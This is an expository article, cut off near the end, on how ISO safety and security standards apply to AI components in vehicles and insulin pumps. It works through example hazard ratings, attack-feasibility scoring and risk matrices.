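# Safety and security assurance of AI components in medical devices and automated vehicles

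## Safety, security and the approval of AI components

Safety engineering deals with harm that a machine may cause by accident, and security engineering with harm that someone may cause on purpose. Makers of medical devices and road vehicles need both, because an insulin pump or a car can injure people when a part fails or when an intruder tampers with it. In a hazard analysis, engineers look for conditions in which the product could hurt someone. In a threat analysis, often done by a different team, engineers look for things an attacker could do. In each case, they then rate the risks and set safety or security requirements. Regulators want evidence of both safety and security before they allow the product on the market. Many of these products now contain a trained AI model, but engineers devised both analyses mainly for hardware and hand-written software.

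### The basic terms

An electric garage door can illustrate the vocabulary. The door is heavy, moves on command from a remote control, and may have a child standing under it. An injury to the child would be the harm. In ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards organisations for people who draft safety standards, harm also includes damage to property and the environment.

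A hazard is a condition of a system that can lead to harm, whatever caused it. Here, the hazard is the door coming down while someone is beneath it. ISO/IEC define a hazard more broadly, as any potential source of harm, so the weight of the door would count as one. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. The probability depends on how often people come near the hazard, how likely the dangerous event is, and whether anyone could avoid or limit the injury. An adult can usually step clear of a closing door but a toddler often cannot, so the same door is riskier in a house with small children.

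ISO/IEC define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Which risks are tolerable depends on the context and on society's current values. No product is free of all risk, and ISO/IEC advise drafters to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet" because buyers may take the word "safety" for a guarantee. They also expect designers to allow for misuse that results from predictable human behaviour, such as children rolling under a closing door.

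A burglar could record the radio signal of the remote control and play it back the next day. A possible deliberate act like this, which could damage a system or make it cause harm, is a threat. If the remote control sends the same code every time, that is the vulnerability. ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), the security standard for vehicles, defines a vulnerability as a weakness that an attacker can exploit, and a weakness as a defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour. The remote control works as its designers intended, so its weakness is a characteristic rather than a defect. Security is also a matter of degree, since the standard calls only for sufficient protection of the things worth protecting.

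Safety and security engineers measure risk differently. ISO/SAE replace the probability of harm with attack feasibility, a rating of how easily someone could carry out the attack, and combine it with the impact. This makes sense because an engineer can test a few thousand door springs to work out how often they break, but nobody can work out in the same way how often burglars will choose a particular door. That frequency will also jump when a shop starts selling a cheap device for replaying signals.

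A security threat can create a safety hazard, and a safety feature can create a security weakness. A burglar who replays a garage door's signal may bring the door down on a child. Many garage doors also have a light beam near the floor that makes the door go back up when something blocks it, so a burglar can keep the garage open by sliding a branch into the beam as the owner drives away. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全*, an essay prompted by Chinese engineers' use of one word for both safety and security, cites a distinction from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in critical software. They say that safety concerns the harm a system may do to its environment, and security the harm the environment may do to the system. Zhao warns that this definition is incomplete because safety and security affect each other. An attack can make a medical device deliver the wrong dose, while remote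 diagnostic interfaces and emergency maintenance passwords, which engineers add to keep a system safe, also give attackers a way in.

### What an AI component is

An AI component is a trained model that performs one function inside a larger device or vehicle. The rest of the product is ordinary hardware and software.

A driverless car might use a camera model to detect pedestrians. The cameras deliver images many times a second, and for each image the model outputs the places where a person appears to be, with a score for each. When a score passes a set threshold and the person is in the car's path, conventional software applies the brakes. If the model misses a person, the car may hit them. If it reports a person who is not there, the car brakes hard for no reason and the vehicle behind may run into it. Engineers can lower the threshold so that the model misses fewer people, but it will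 then report more people who are not there.

A medical example is an insulin pump for a person with type 1 diabetes, whose body makes little or no insulin. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, a model forecasts the level for the next half hour or so, and a dosing program uses the forecast to set the pump. The program needs a forecast because insulin acts slowly and can't be removed once it is in the body. If the forecast is too high, the pump may deliver too much insulin, and the wearer's blood glucose may fall low enough to cause unconsciousness or death. If it is too low, the wearer gets too little insulin and glucose rises, which usually causes harm more slowly. A dosing error takes much longer to develop than the car's error, which is over in a second or two, so a wearer who is awake has more time to respond.

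Engineers build conventional software by writing down its requirements, specifying how it will meet them, and then writing the code. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, divide the checking into three tasks: showing that the specification meets the requirements, that the code meets the specification, and that any code beyond the requirements does no harm. This approach suits the pump's dosing program well, because a limit on how much the pump may deliver in an hour is easy to write down and an engineer can check the code against it.

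Nobody can write a rule of that kind for what a pedestrian looks like. It would have to describe, in terms of the brightness and colour of individual pixels, both a woman in a raincoat pushing a pram at dusk and a man half hidden by a van. So developers collect many images, have people mark the pedestrians in them, and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its output agrees with the marks. A model may have millions or billions of weights, and an engineer who reads them learns almost nothing about what it will do with the next image. Developers train the glucose model in the same way, using records of past glucose readings and doses.

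In a machine-learning component, the training data implicitly serves as much of the specification. Bloomfield and Rushby say the hope behind machine learning is that a system that works on its training examples will also work on all similar ones. No document defines which cases count as similar. If the training images include few people in wheelchairs, or the glucose records come mostly from adults and the wearer is fourteen, the code contains no error for a review to find. Anyone who can alter the training data can also alter the finished model's behaviour without touching the program.

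Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers need near-complete understanding of a system's critical parts, but cannot get it for machine-learned parts. They propose surrounding the model with simpler, conventional components that intervene when it goes wrong. How well this works depends on the product. Capping an insulin dose takes only a record of recent doses and some arithmetic, but checking a pedestrian detector takes a second detector. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that a guard that must perceive the road will usually need machine learning too.

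### Assurance and approval

Assurance is the work of giving people good reason to be confident in a system. On a University of York page, Richard Hawkins describes it for a self-driving car or a drone as understanding what must be done so that people are confident it will operate safely. This work usually produces an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure. The argument has a top-level claim, such as "the car brakes in time for pedestrians in its path". Narrower claims support it, and test results, analyses and records of how the engineers built the system support those. An assurance case about safety is called a safety case, and ISO/SAE call the equivalent for vehicle security a cybersecurity case.

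A manufacturer cannot practically test a product for long enough to show that it meets the strictest safety requirements. By Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb, if a system has run for a number of hours without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it, it has about an even chance of running for the same number of hours again without failing. Regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's critical systems no more than about once in a billion hours of flight. To support that figure by testing alone, the manufacturer would have to run the system for about a billion hours, or some 115,000 years.

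The same problem is milder for cars. Human drivers in the United States have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles. A driverless car ten times as safe would have about one. Driving a billion miles at an average of 25 miles an hour takes 40 million hours, which is more than four years of continuous driving for a fleet of a thousand cars. A tenfold improvement in safety may not satisfy the public either. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, then head of Volkswagen, as saying that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, compared with about 3,200 road deaths there now.

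Engineers can do less testing if they understand how a system works. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if engineers are already 95 per cent confident from analysis of the design that a system contains no relevant faults, a failure-free test supports confidence in about ten times as many further hours. They add that systems with machine-learned components may not get this benefit because this prior analysis is missing. An AI component therefore needs more testing than conventional software for the same degree of confidence.

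The manufacturer and its suppliers produce nearly all the evidence. In a car, the braking system, the camera and the model may come from different firms, and ISO/SAE provide for an agreement between customer and supplier on who does which part of the security work. Several parties then judge the evidence. Some are assessors who work inside or alongside the company. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), a general standard known to engineers as IEC 61508, sets minimum levels of independence for them. Others are commercial certification bodies outside the company, which check products against a standard. IEC writes the standard but does not certify products itself.

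Approval is a regulator's permission to sell or operate the product, and the routes to it differ between medical devices and vehicles and between countries. Standards are not legally binding by themselves. ISO says on its page about the vehicle security standard that the standard is not legally mandatory, but that regulation and industry expectations are making it a requirement in practice.

### How the two disciplines came apart

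The 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?* explains that functional safety is the branch of safety that depends on a protective system working correctly. The light beam on the garage door is one such system. The discipline grew out of the study of equipment failures, such as sticking relays and jammed valves, which occur at rates engineers can measure. IEC 61508 still reflects this origin in its numerical targets for failure. For a single system in continuous use, the lowest rate a manufacturer may claim is one dangerous failure in a billion hours.

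Software does not wear out, so its faults are design mistakes, which fit the scheme less well. IEC acknowledges that in general nobody can put a probability on such faults. Instead, a manufacturer that has met all the requirements of the standard may treat the numerical target as achieved. This uses the quality of the development process in place of a measurement, which is reasonable only if the process governs how the product behaves.

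The first edition of IEC 61508, published in December 1998, excluded from its scope any precautions that might be needed to stop unauthorised people from impairing a safety system (IEC, 1998). In the second edition, published in April 2010, IEC told engineers to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions during hazard analysis but again left the precautions to other standards. Voting on a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. According to its scope text, the third edition will still contain no requirements on malevolent action beyond the hazard analysis (IEC, 2026). The new scope mentions artificial intelligence as a class of software technology but gives no detailed rules for it.

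The car industry also based its safety standard on IEC 61508. ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, adapts IEC 61508 to the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. It appeared in November 2011, and a second edition followed in 2018. According to ISO, the 2011 standard covers hazards that arise when a system malfunctions, but not how well the system performs when it works as intended. A camera model that misses a pedestrian in fog may have no fault in this sense. Engineers call such a shortfall a performance insufficiency, and the industry later wrote a separate standard, ISO 21448, to address it.

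The main standard for medical devices, ISO 14971, covers risk management in general and does not descend from IEC 61508. BSI's *Risk management*, a history by the British standards body, traces it to a European standard, EN 1441, which became ISO 14971-1 in 1998 and covered only risk analysis. The first full edition, in 2000, covered the whole risk management process, including the monitoring of devices already in use. New editions came out in 2007 and 2019. UL, a testing and certification company, lists the addition of system security among the main changes in 2019. The general risk standard for medical devices therefore includes security, while the car industry has a separate standard for it.

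Security engineering began with shared computers, where the problem was to keep each user away from what belonged to the others. It dealt with intruders, passwords and access rights, and with the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. It reached cars late, and SAE International's *Cybersecurity Guidebook for Cyber-Physical Vehicle Systems* (J3061, January 2016) gathered practices already in use into a set of recommendations. ISO/SAE 21434, the vehicle security standard that defines vulnerability and attack feasibility, replaced it in August 2021, almost ten years after ISO 26262 appeared. The two standards are linked, because the only document that ISO/SAE 21434 lists as indispensable for its application is the part of ISO 26262 that contains the hazard analysis.

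By then, the separation between safety and security had been criticised for some time. Paul (2015) observed in *On The Meaning Of Security For Safety (S4S)* that safety engineers had traditionally ignored malevolent behaviour, and that the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged industrial equipment in Iran, had changed the situation. Institutions have responded more slowly than researchers. Menon and Vidalis found that safety and cyber security in the United Kingdom have very different regulators and methods of judging risk. British safety law requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, which leaves engineers some freedom in how they reduce them. Menon and Vidalis also point out that an intruder can undermine a safety argument without touching the function it protects, by breaking down the separation between critical software and the rest or by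 disabling a backup system that the safety engineers were counting on.

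## How hazard analysis works

Car makers follow a procedure in ISO 26262 called hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) before anyone has designed the hardware or written the code. It produces a list of safety requirements for the whole vehicle, each with a grade that determines how strictly engineers must develop everything that helps to meet it. VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), a guide from the German car industry association, rates the effort as low compared with other risk analyses. A safety officer typically does the analysis with advice from the developers, and often records it in a table.

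### The function and its malfunctions

Engineers begin with an item definition, which describes what one function of the vehicle should do, its limits and what it connects to. Schildbach (2018) explains in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* that an item must contain at least a sensor, a controller and an actuator. In a driverless car, the whole function of braking for pedestrians, from the camera to the brakes, is therefore an item, but the camera model alone is not. The model later gets its grade from that function.

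An item definition is much harder to write for a driverless car than for an airbag, because the car has to cope with all kinds of roads, weather, animals and other drivers. Schildbach warns that the number of requirements grows rapidly and may even become infinite. One remedy is to limit the car to a well-defined environment, called its operational design domain.

Next, the engineers list the ways the function could go wrong, and many use guide words to do this. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026), a study of driverless vehicles in a depot, applies four to each function: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, and intermittent. For pedestrian braking, these correspond to a car that does not brake, brakes too hard or for no reason, brakes too weakly, or brakes on and off. The engineers do not need to know the cause, such as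 a broken wire or a programming error, at this stage.

A thorough list of hazards depends on knowing how people use the vehicle. Becker, Nasser and Brewer (2020), in *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications*, examined nine driver assistance systems for city buses. They combined guide words with STPA, a method for finding unsafe commands as well as broken parts, and found 18 vehicle-level hazards. Two of these do not exist in cars: the bus moves while its passenger door is open, or it stops too far from the kerb for people with limited mobility to get off safely.

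The danger of a malfunction depends on the situation, so engineers combine each hazard with driving situations. ISO 26262 calls each combination a hazardous event. For example, brake failure may hurt nobody on an empty road but can kill outside a school. Becker and colleagues built their situations from 13 categories, including speed, road type, weather, and whether passengers were standing.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

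The engineers give each hazardous event three ratings:

- Severity (S) runs from S0, no injuries, through S1, light or moderate injuries, and S2, severe injuries that people will probably survive, to S3, injuries that people may not survive.
- Exposure (E) runs from E0 to E4 and measures how likely the vehicle is to be in the driving situation.
- Controllability (C) runs from C0 to C3 and measures how easily the driver or someone else involved could still prevent the harm.

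The three ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL. ISO 26262 gives the level in a table, but Schildbach points out that adding the three numbers gives the same result. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A sum of 6 or less, or a zero in any of the three, means QM ("quality management"), which requires only the company's ordinary quality procedures.

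A driverless car that fails to detect a pedestrian in town may kill the person, so the severity is S3. Cars meet pedestrians there all the time, so the exposure is E4. Nobody is at the wheel to brake, and the pedestrian may have no time to get out of the way, so the controllability is C3. These ratings add up to 10, which gives ASIL D. If the car brakes hard needlessly, a rear-end collision might cause severe but survivable injuries, and most drivers who keep their distance can stop in time. That could be S2, E4 and C2, which add up to 8, or ASIL B.

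| Hazardous event | S | E | C | Sum | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car does not brake for a pedestrian in town | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | ASIL D |
| Same failure, with an attentive driver who can usually brake | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | ASIL C |
| Car brakes hard for no reason in town traffic | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | ASIL B |
| Car brakes for no reason at walking pace in a car park | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | QM |

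Adding the ratings makes sense if each step stands for roughly a factor of ten. In the annex of ISO 26262, E3 covers situations that take up 1 to 10 per cent of driving time, and E4 covers those that take up more. Becker and colleagues describe C2 as a hazard that 90 to 99 per cent of drivers can avert, and C3 as one that fewer than 90 per cent can. One step down on either scale therefore means about a tenth as many accidents. The severity scale lacks this basis because nobody has established that a death is ten times as bad as a severe injury.

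Exposure rates how often the car is in a given situation, not how often the function fails. E4 means the car is often near pedestrians, and the grade then determines how rarely the braking may fail. Engineers can therefore lower a grade by describing the situation too narrowly. "A pedestrian in town" is E4, but "a pedestrian with a pram stepping out between two vans in the rain at dusk" might be E1. That would cut the sum from 10 to 7 and the grade from D to A, although the car is the same. Becker and colleagues note that situations must be defined broadly enough to prevent this.

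*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) points out that engineers can also count exposure in two ways: by how often a situation occurs or by how much of the driving time it takes up. A commuter may cross a railway line on every trip but spend only a few seconds on it. The crossing is then E4 by frequency and E2 by duration, so a failure rated S3 and C3 would be ASIL D by the first method and ASIL B by the second. Exposure also varies with local conditions. Becker and colleagues used national averages, but a steep hill that most drivers seldom climb may be on a bus's route every hour.

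Despite this freedom, trained engineers can agree fairly well. For *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 hazard analysis cases from the car industry, all about unintended acceleration or drive force. Two engineers reviewed each case and agreed on about 90 per cent of the entries, and a senior colleague settled the rest. The engineers had practised on the definitions and difficult cases beforehand, so teams at different companies may agree less often. Wu and colleagues also gave the cases to nine language models, including GPT-5.5. The models described the hazards plausibly but often got the grades wrong, and misjudging controllability was a major cause.

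Automation changes the controllability rating most. According to Schildbach, the rating will generally rise to C3 when the person in the car may be unable to take over, which pushes most safety goals towards the strictest grades. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes basing the rating on recorded evidence, including tests in which engineers deliberately introduce faults and studies of how human observers respond.

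### What each grade demands

For each hazardous event with an ASIL, the engineers write a safety goal, such as "the car shall brake for pedestrians in its path". A goal that covers several events takes the highest ASIL among them. The engineers break each goal down into requirements for the sensors, computers and software, and each requirement inherits the goal's ASIL. A component that serves several goals must meet the highest ASIL among them. For example, a camera model used both to brake for pedestrians (ASIL D) and to prevent needless braking (ASIL B) would have to meet ASIL D.

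For hardware, the grade sets a limit on random failures. Schildbach gives targets of 10 failures per billion hours for ASIL D and 100 for ASIL B and C. If a million cars each drive 400 hours a year, the ASIL D target allows about four dangerous failures a year across the fleet, and the ASIL B and C target allows about forty.

For software, ISO 26262 recommends development methods according to the ASIL grade instead of setting a failure rate. According to *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), the standard highly recommends that ASIL C software keep working in a reduced form after an error, and that ASIL D software also have independent parallel redundancy, in which separate software does the same job at the same time. Tests should exercise every branch of the program at ASIL B, and at ASIL D they should also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

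Engineers can reduce this burden by splitting a requirement between two redundant parts, each with a lower grade, provided the parts are sufficiently independent. Schildbach notes that this gives little protection in software, because separate teams writing the same program tend to make the same mistakes. Redundancy can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. If either of two detectors can trigger the brakes, the car will miss fewer pedestrians but brake needlessly more often.

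Most cars deal with a detected fault by switching the function off and warning the driver. Schildbach describes this as a tacit assumption of ISO 26262 that fails for automated vehicles, which have to keep working until they have stopped somewhere safe.

### Harm without a fault

ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF, 2022), covers cases that ISO 26262 leaves out because nothing has malfunctioned, such as a camera model missing a pedestrian in fog.

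In this standard, harm begins with a performance insufficiency, such as a model that detects people poorly when they hardly stand out from the background. A triggering condition, such as fog, exposes the weakness, and the car fails to brake. If someone is in its path, the car may hit them. Engineers can intervene at several points by adding radar, training the model on more images taken in fog, or barring the car from driving itself when visibility is poor.

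The analysis uses severity and controllability but gives no ASIL. If both are above zero, the engineers must estimate the remaining risk and compare it with an acceptance criterion. They might require the car to be at least as safe as a competent human driver, and turn this into a test target, such as no more than one dangerous event per million kilometres. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, a car would have to drive about three million kilometres without one. Schildbach adds that, strictly speaking, the engineers may not change the system during such a test, though they will usually want to fix any problem they find.

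ISO 21448 also sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. *Conceptual Approaches to Identify the Hazardous Scenarios in Safety Analysis* (Khatun, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) treats unknown hazardous scenarios as the most critical for automated driving. Fog is a known hazardous scenario, while two people carrying a mattress across the road may be an unknown one until a test car meets them. The paper suggests starting with known hazardous scenarios and varying details such as the speed, light or pedestrian's position in simulation. This can uncover unknown hazardous scenarios, but no one can count how many remain.

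### AI components without an ASIL

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), by Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm, argues that a QM result from a hazard analysis does not show that a component is harmless, and that engineers should not stop there. Their example is hands-off driving, in which the car steers itself on certain motorways while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. A perception system, usually built on AI, checks whether the car is on a permitted road. Suppose the car is on an ordinary road beside a motorway, but the system places it on the motorway. The car offers hands-off driving and the driver accepts. The car may then leave its lane and hit another vehicle.

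Abbaspour and colleagues rated this hazard S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability. The sum is 6, which gives a rating of QM (quality management). They used the same severity and controllability under ISO 21448, which requires an assessment of the remaining risk because both are above zero. They assumed that this risk was too high, without assessing it, and derived safety requirements.

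The example therefore shows that a QM grade does not settle whether a component is safe, but it does not show that this component is dangerous. The QM grade is also sensitive to small changes in the ratings. If the exposure were E3, because the car is sold in a region where many ordinary roads run beside motorways, the sum would be 7 and the grade ASIL A. The same would happen if the controllability were C3, which is plausible for a driver who has let go of the wheel and trusts the car's estimate of its location.

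The requirements that Abbaspour and colleagues derive show how hard it is to set numerical safety targets for an AI component. They require the system to judge correctly at least 99 per cent of the time whether it is on a permitted road, to make no more than one false judgment in ten hours, and to compute its confidence at least five times a second. If each computation counts as a judgment, an error rate of 1 per cent means at least 180 errors an hour. The two accuracy targets are consistent only if the developers define a judgment differently, for instance as one per road. Abbaspour and colleagues present the list as a proof of concept.

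Other sources support their general point. VDA also considers ISO 21448 relevant to functions without an ASIL. In the bus study by Becker and colleagues, only the object detection and collision avoidance system, one of nine systems, received QM throughout. Abbaspour and colleagues propose a full ISO 21448 analysis for every AI perception component. Where that analysis finds a hazard, they would also apply ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles.

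### Medical devices

ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, has no ratings for exposure and controllability. Manufacturers trace how a hazard could lead to harm and estimate the probability. For the insulin pump with a glucose model, the hazard is the insulin itself, because ISO 14971 uses "hazard" in the same broad sense as ISO/IEC's guide. In one possible sequence of events, the wearer takes paracetamol at bedtime, which makes some glucose sensors read too high, so the model forecasts high glucose and the pump delivers extra insulin. The hazardous situation is that the wearer is asleep with too much insulin in the body. The harm is a seizure, unconsciousness or death.

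The probability of harm depends on how often the hazardous situation arises and how often it then leads to harm. Suppose the pump overdoses a wearer on one night in 1,000, and one in 50 of these overdoses causes serious harm. The probability of serious harm is then one in 50,000 per night for each wearer, so among 10,000 wearers, someone would suffer serious harm about every five days.

The manufacturer then reduces the risk, preferably through safer design, next through protective measures, and last through warnings and training. A cap on the hourly dose would help here, but a low-glucose alarm would not, because it relies on the same sensor, which is reading too high. A warning about paracetamol in the manual works only if the wearer remembers it. Each measure can also create new risks. For example, a cap that is too low may leave the wearer short of insulin after a large meal.

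Residual risk is the risk that remains after control measures are in place. ISO 14971 does not set a limit for it, so the manufacturer has to define acceptable risk in advance. If the residual risk is above that limit and further reduction is not practicable, the manufacturer may still argue that the medical benefit outweighs it. For example, people with type 1 diabetes can have dangerously low blood sugar when they inject insulin by hand, so a pump that causes a few such episodes but prevents many more may be acceptable. Such benefits do not affect an ISO 26262 grade.

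The probability of harm from software is often unknown. If a manufacturer cannot estimate it, ISO 14971 requires a list of the possible consequences instead. IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, likewise classifies software mainly by the worst injury it could contribute to after other safeguards are taken into account. Class C is for death or serious injury, class B for lesser injuries, and class A for software that poses no unacceptable risk.

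### Fault trees and failure mode analysis

Once engineers have a design, they use other methods to find out what could cause a hazard. In a fault tree, they start with an unwanted event, such as "the car does not brake for a pedestrian", and work backwards to its causes. They join causes with "or" if any one of them is enough and with "and" if all must occur together. If a camera and a radar each fail in one hour out of 10,000, the car needs only one of them, and the failures are independent, both will fail together in one hour out of 100 million. Heavy snow can blind both sensors, so their failures are not always independent. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers work in the other direction. They ask how each function of each part could fail and follow the effects upwards. They rate each failure by how severe it is, how often it occurs and how easily they can detect it.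 VDA recommends both methods for software, but usually without probabilities.

### What the procedure takes as given

Hazard analysis assumes that causes of harm occur at some rate and are not deliberately timed. Chips fail at random, and fog forms regardless of who is on the road. A programming error is present from the start, but the conditions that trigger it also occur at some rate in ordinary driving.

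Engineers can use the exposure rating because they assume that faults happen independently of the driving situation. Suppose a fault disables a car's brakes for a few seconds at a random time. This is very unlikely to happen just as a train approaches a level crossing ahead, so engineers might rate that situation S3, E1 and C3, which gives ASIL A. An attacker who can disable the brakes by radio can wait for the train, so the rarity of the situation no longer protects anyone. With E4 in place of E1, the grade would be ASIL D.

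The other estimates have the same weakness. Controllability ratings are based on an average driver in a fit state, but an attacker can pick a tired one. A fault tree multiplies the probabilities of two independent sensor failures, but an intruder in the car's network may be able to switch off both sensors with one command. In the pump example, the overdose happened on one night in 1,000 because the wearer seldom took paracetamol at bedtime. An intruder who can falsify the sensor readings can cause it every night.

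## How threat analysis works

Car makers deal with deliberate harm in a separate procedure, threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Its steps come from ISO/SAE 21434, the security standard for vehicles. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) points out that the standard specifies what engineers must produce but not how, so companies use their own versions of the procedure. As in a hazard analysis, the engineers begin by defining the item. They also sketch its computers and connections and write down any security assumptions, for example that certain messages are encrypted.

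### From assets to attack paths

An asset is anything in the item worth protecting, such as a sensor, a program or a stream of messages. For each asset, the engineers ask what would happen if it lost one of three security properties. Confidentiality means that unauthorised people cannot read it, integrity means that nobody can improperly change it, and availability means that the car can use it when needed. For pedestrian braking, the assets include the camera images, the model's list of detected people and the messages that activate the brakes.

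A damage scenario describes the consequence for road users. If the list of detected people loses its integrity, the car may fail to brake and hit someone. Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe the opposite case, in which false messages make a car brake fully at high speed and another vehicle collides with it.

A threat scenario describes how an asset could lose a security property. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) advises engineers to name the lost property at this stage and leave the attack technique for later. For example, "the detections lose their integrity" is a threat scenario, and printing a misleading pattern is one technique that could cause it. Engineers who start from a technique may overlook an easier route to the same result. They might pay for laboratory tests of a chip's encryption when anyone can read the key through a connector left open after development.

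An attack path is the sequence of steps that leads to the threat scenario. Engineers can work down from the attacker's goal with an attack tree, which resembles a fault tree, or up from known weaknesses in the parts. *An Orchestration Model for TARA across Vehicle Manufacturers and Suppliers* (Song, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical remote path. The attacker breaks into the unit that connects the car to the outside world, then gets through the gateway between the car's internal networks, and finally reaches the computer that controls driving.

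### Impact and attack feasibility

The engineers rate the safety, financial, operational and privacy impacts of each damage scenario as negligible, moderate, major or severe. The safety rating follows the severity scale of ISO 26262, so a scenario that could kill a pedestrian has a severe safety impact.

They then rate the feasibility of each attack path. ISO/SAE 21434 gives three example methods in an annex. The most detailed assigns points for the effort an attacker needs, so a low total means an easy attack. Breier and Hou reproduce the annex's values:

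| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 day 0, 1 week 1, 1 month 4, 6 months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

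Elapsed time includes finding the weakness as well as using it. The window of opportunity covers how easily and for how long the attacker can access the target. A total score of 0 to 13 means high attack feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

The points apply to the whole path. If one step needs an expert and another only a proficient attacker, the path needs an expert, as in a worked example in *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020). Time adds up over the steps. Two three-week steps would score 4 points each on their own, but together they take six weeks and score 17.

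Impact and feasibility together give a risk value from 1 to 5. In the standard's example matrix, a severe impact gives 2 for very low feasibility, 3 for low, 4 for medium and 5 for high. A major impact gives one less at each feasibility level. If several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the standard suggests using the most feasible one.

### Two attacks on pedestrian braking

In the first attack, someone pastes a printed pattern on a hoarding beside a crossing, which makes the camera model miss pedestrians who walk in front of the pattern. In the second, someone breaks into the car over the mobile network and blocks braking commands. Either attack can kill a pedestrian, so the impact of both is severe. The ratings below are illustrative.

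| Factor | Printed pattern | Remote intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | three weeks: 4 | four months: 17 |
| Expertise | proficient: 3 | expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | public: 0 | restricted: 3 |
| Window of opportunity | easy: 1 | unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | standard: 0 | specialised: 4 |
| **Total** | **8, high** | **30, very low** |
| **Risk value** | **5** | **2** |

The printed pattern is a far more feasible attack. The attacker needs a printer, some published software and a few minutes at the roadside, and the car's network, computers and encryption all keep working as designed.

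This result depends heavily on what the attacker must know about the model. The table assumes that a pattern developed on a publicly available model also works on the car's model. If the attacker needs the weights of the car's model, which the manufacturer keeps secret, the knowledge factor adds 11 points and the total becomes 19, which is medium. If the work also takes an expert, the total becomes 22, which is low, and the risk value falls from 5 to 3.

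Published ratings show the same sensitivity. In *SoK*, Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) used the points method to rate published attacks on vehicle cameras. Among the attacks on the scene in front of the camera, they rated none that used printed images, stickers or specially made objects as high risk, mostly because the researchers who devised them had assumed the attacker had inside knowledge of the system. The five high-risk attacks in this group used projectors or aimed light and needed no such knowledge. Kühr and colleagues left out elapsed time and based the window of opportunity on the attacker's distance, so their totals do not exactly match the standard's.

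It is also debatable whether a single total can describe the effort needed to attack a model. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, tried to measure this effort for machine-learning models in automated vehicles. They concluded that no single value was sufficient and used four, which engineers have to interpret separately.

### Treatment and security goals

For each threat scenario, the engineers decide whether to avoid the risk, reduce it, share it with another party or retain it. They could avoid the risk from the printed pattern by dropping the braking function, or reduce it by adding a radar, which the pattern cannot affect. If they choose to reduce the risk, they write a security goal, such as "the car shall detect pedestrians even where someone has placed a misleading pattern". They then break this goal down into requirements for individual parts, as they do with a safety goal.

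If a company retains a risk because of an assumption, it records the assumption as a cybersecurity claim. Breier and Hou say that companies commonly act on risk values of 3 and above. A company using that threshold would retain the risk of the remote intrusion and record the claim that the attack takes an expert several months.

### When the method decides the answer

The standard's other two example methods would reverse the order of the two attacks. The simplest is based only on how the attacker reaches the target. An attack over a network rates high, one from an adjacent network medium, a local one low, and one requiring physical access very low. The remote intrusion would rate high, with a risk value of 5. The poster has no obvious place on this scale, because the attacker neither connects to the car nor touches it. An engineer who classed it as physical would rate it very low, with a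 risk value of 2.

The third method uses part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used scale for software weaknesses. It multiplies four numbers and a constant:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V stands for the route of attack, C for its complexity, P for the access rights the attacker needs beforehand, and U for whether a user must do something. Breier and Hou calculate that V is 0.20 for a physical attack and the other three multiply to at most 0.556, so E cannot exceed 0.91. Any E up to 1.05 is rated very low, so a physical attack always gets the lowest rating, however easy it is.

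In one of Breier and Hou's examples, a gateway has an open debug port, a connector that engineers use during development to read a chip's memory. An attacker with a spare unit could use it to extract a secret shared by all cars of that type. The points method gives a total of 3 and a risk value of 4, while the two simpler methods give a risk value of 1. Breier and Hou also looked at ten published hardware attacks on automotive components, all of which needed physical access. The simpler methods would have rated all ten very low. They chose the ten from successful attacks, so the sample cannot show how often a very low rating is correct.

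### Why feasibility replaces probability

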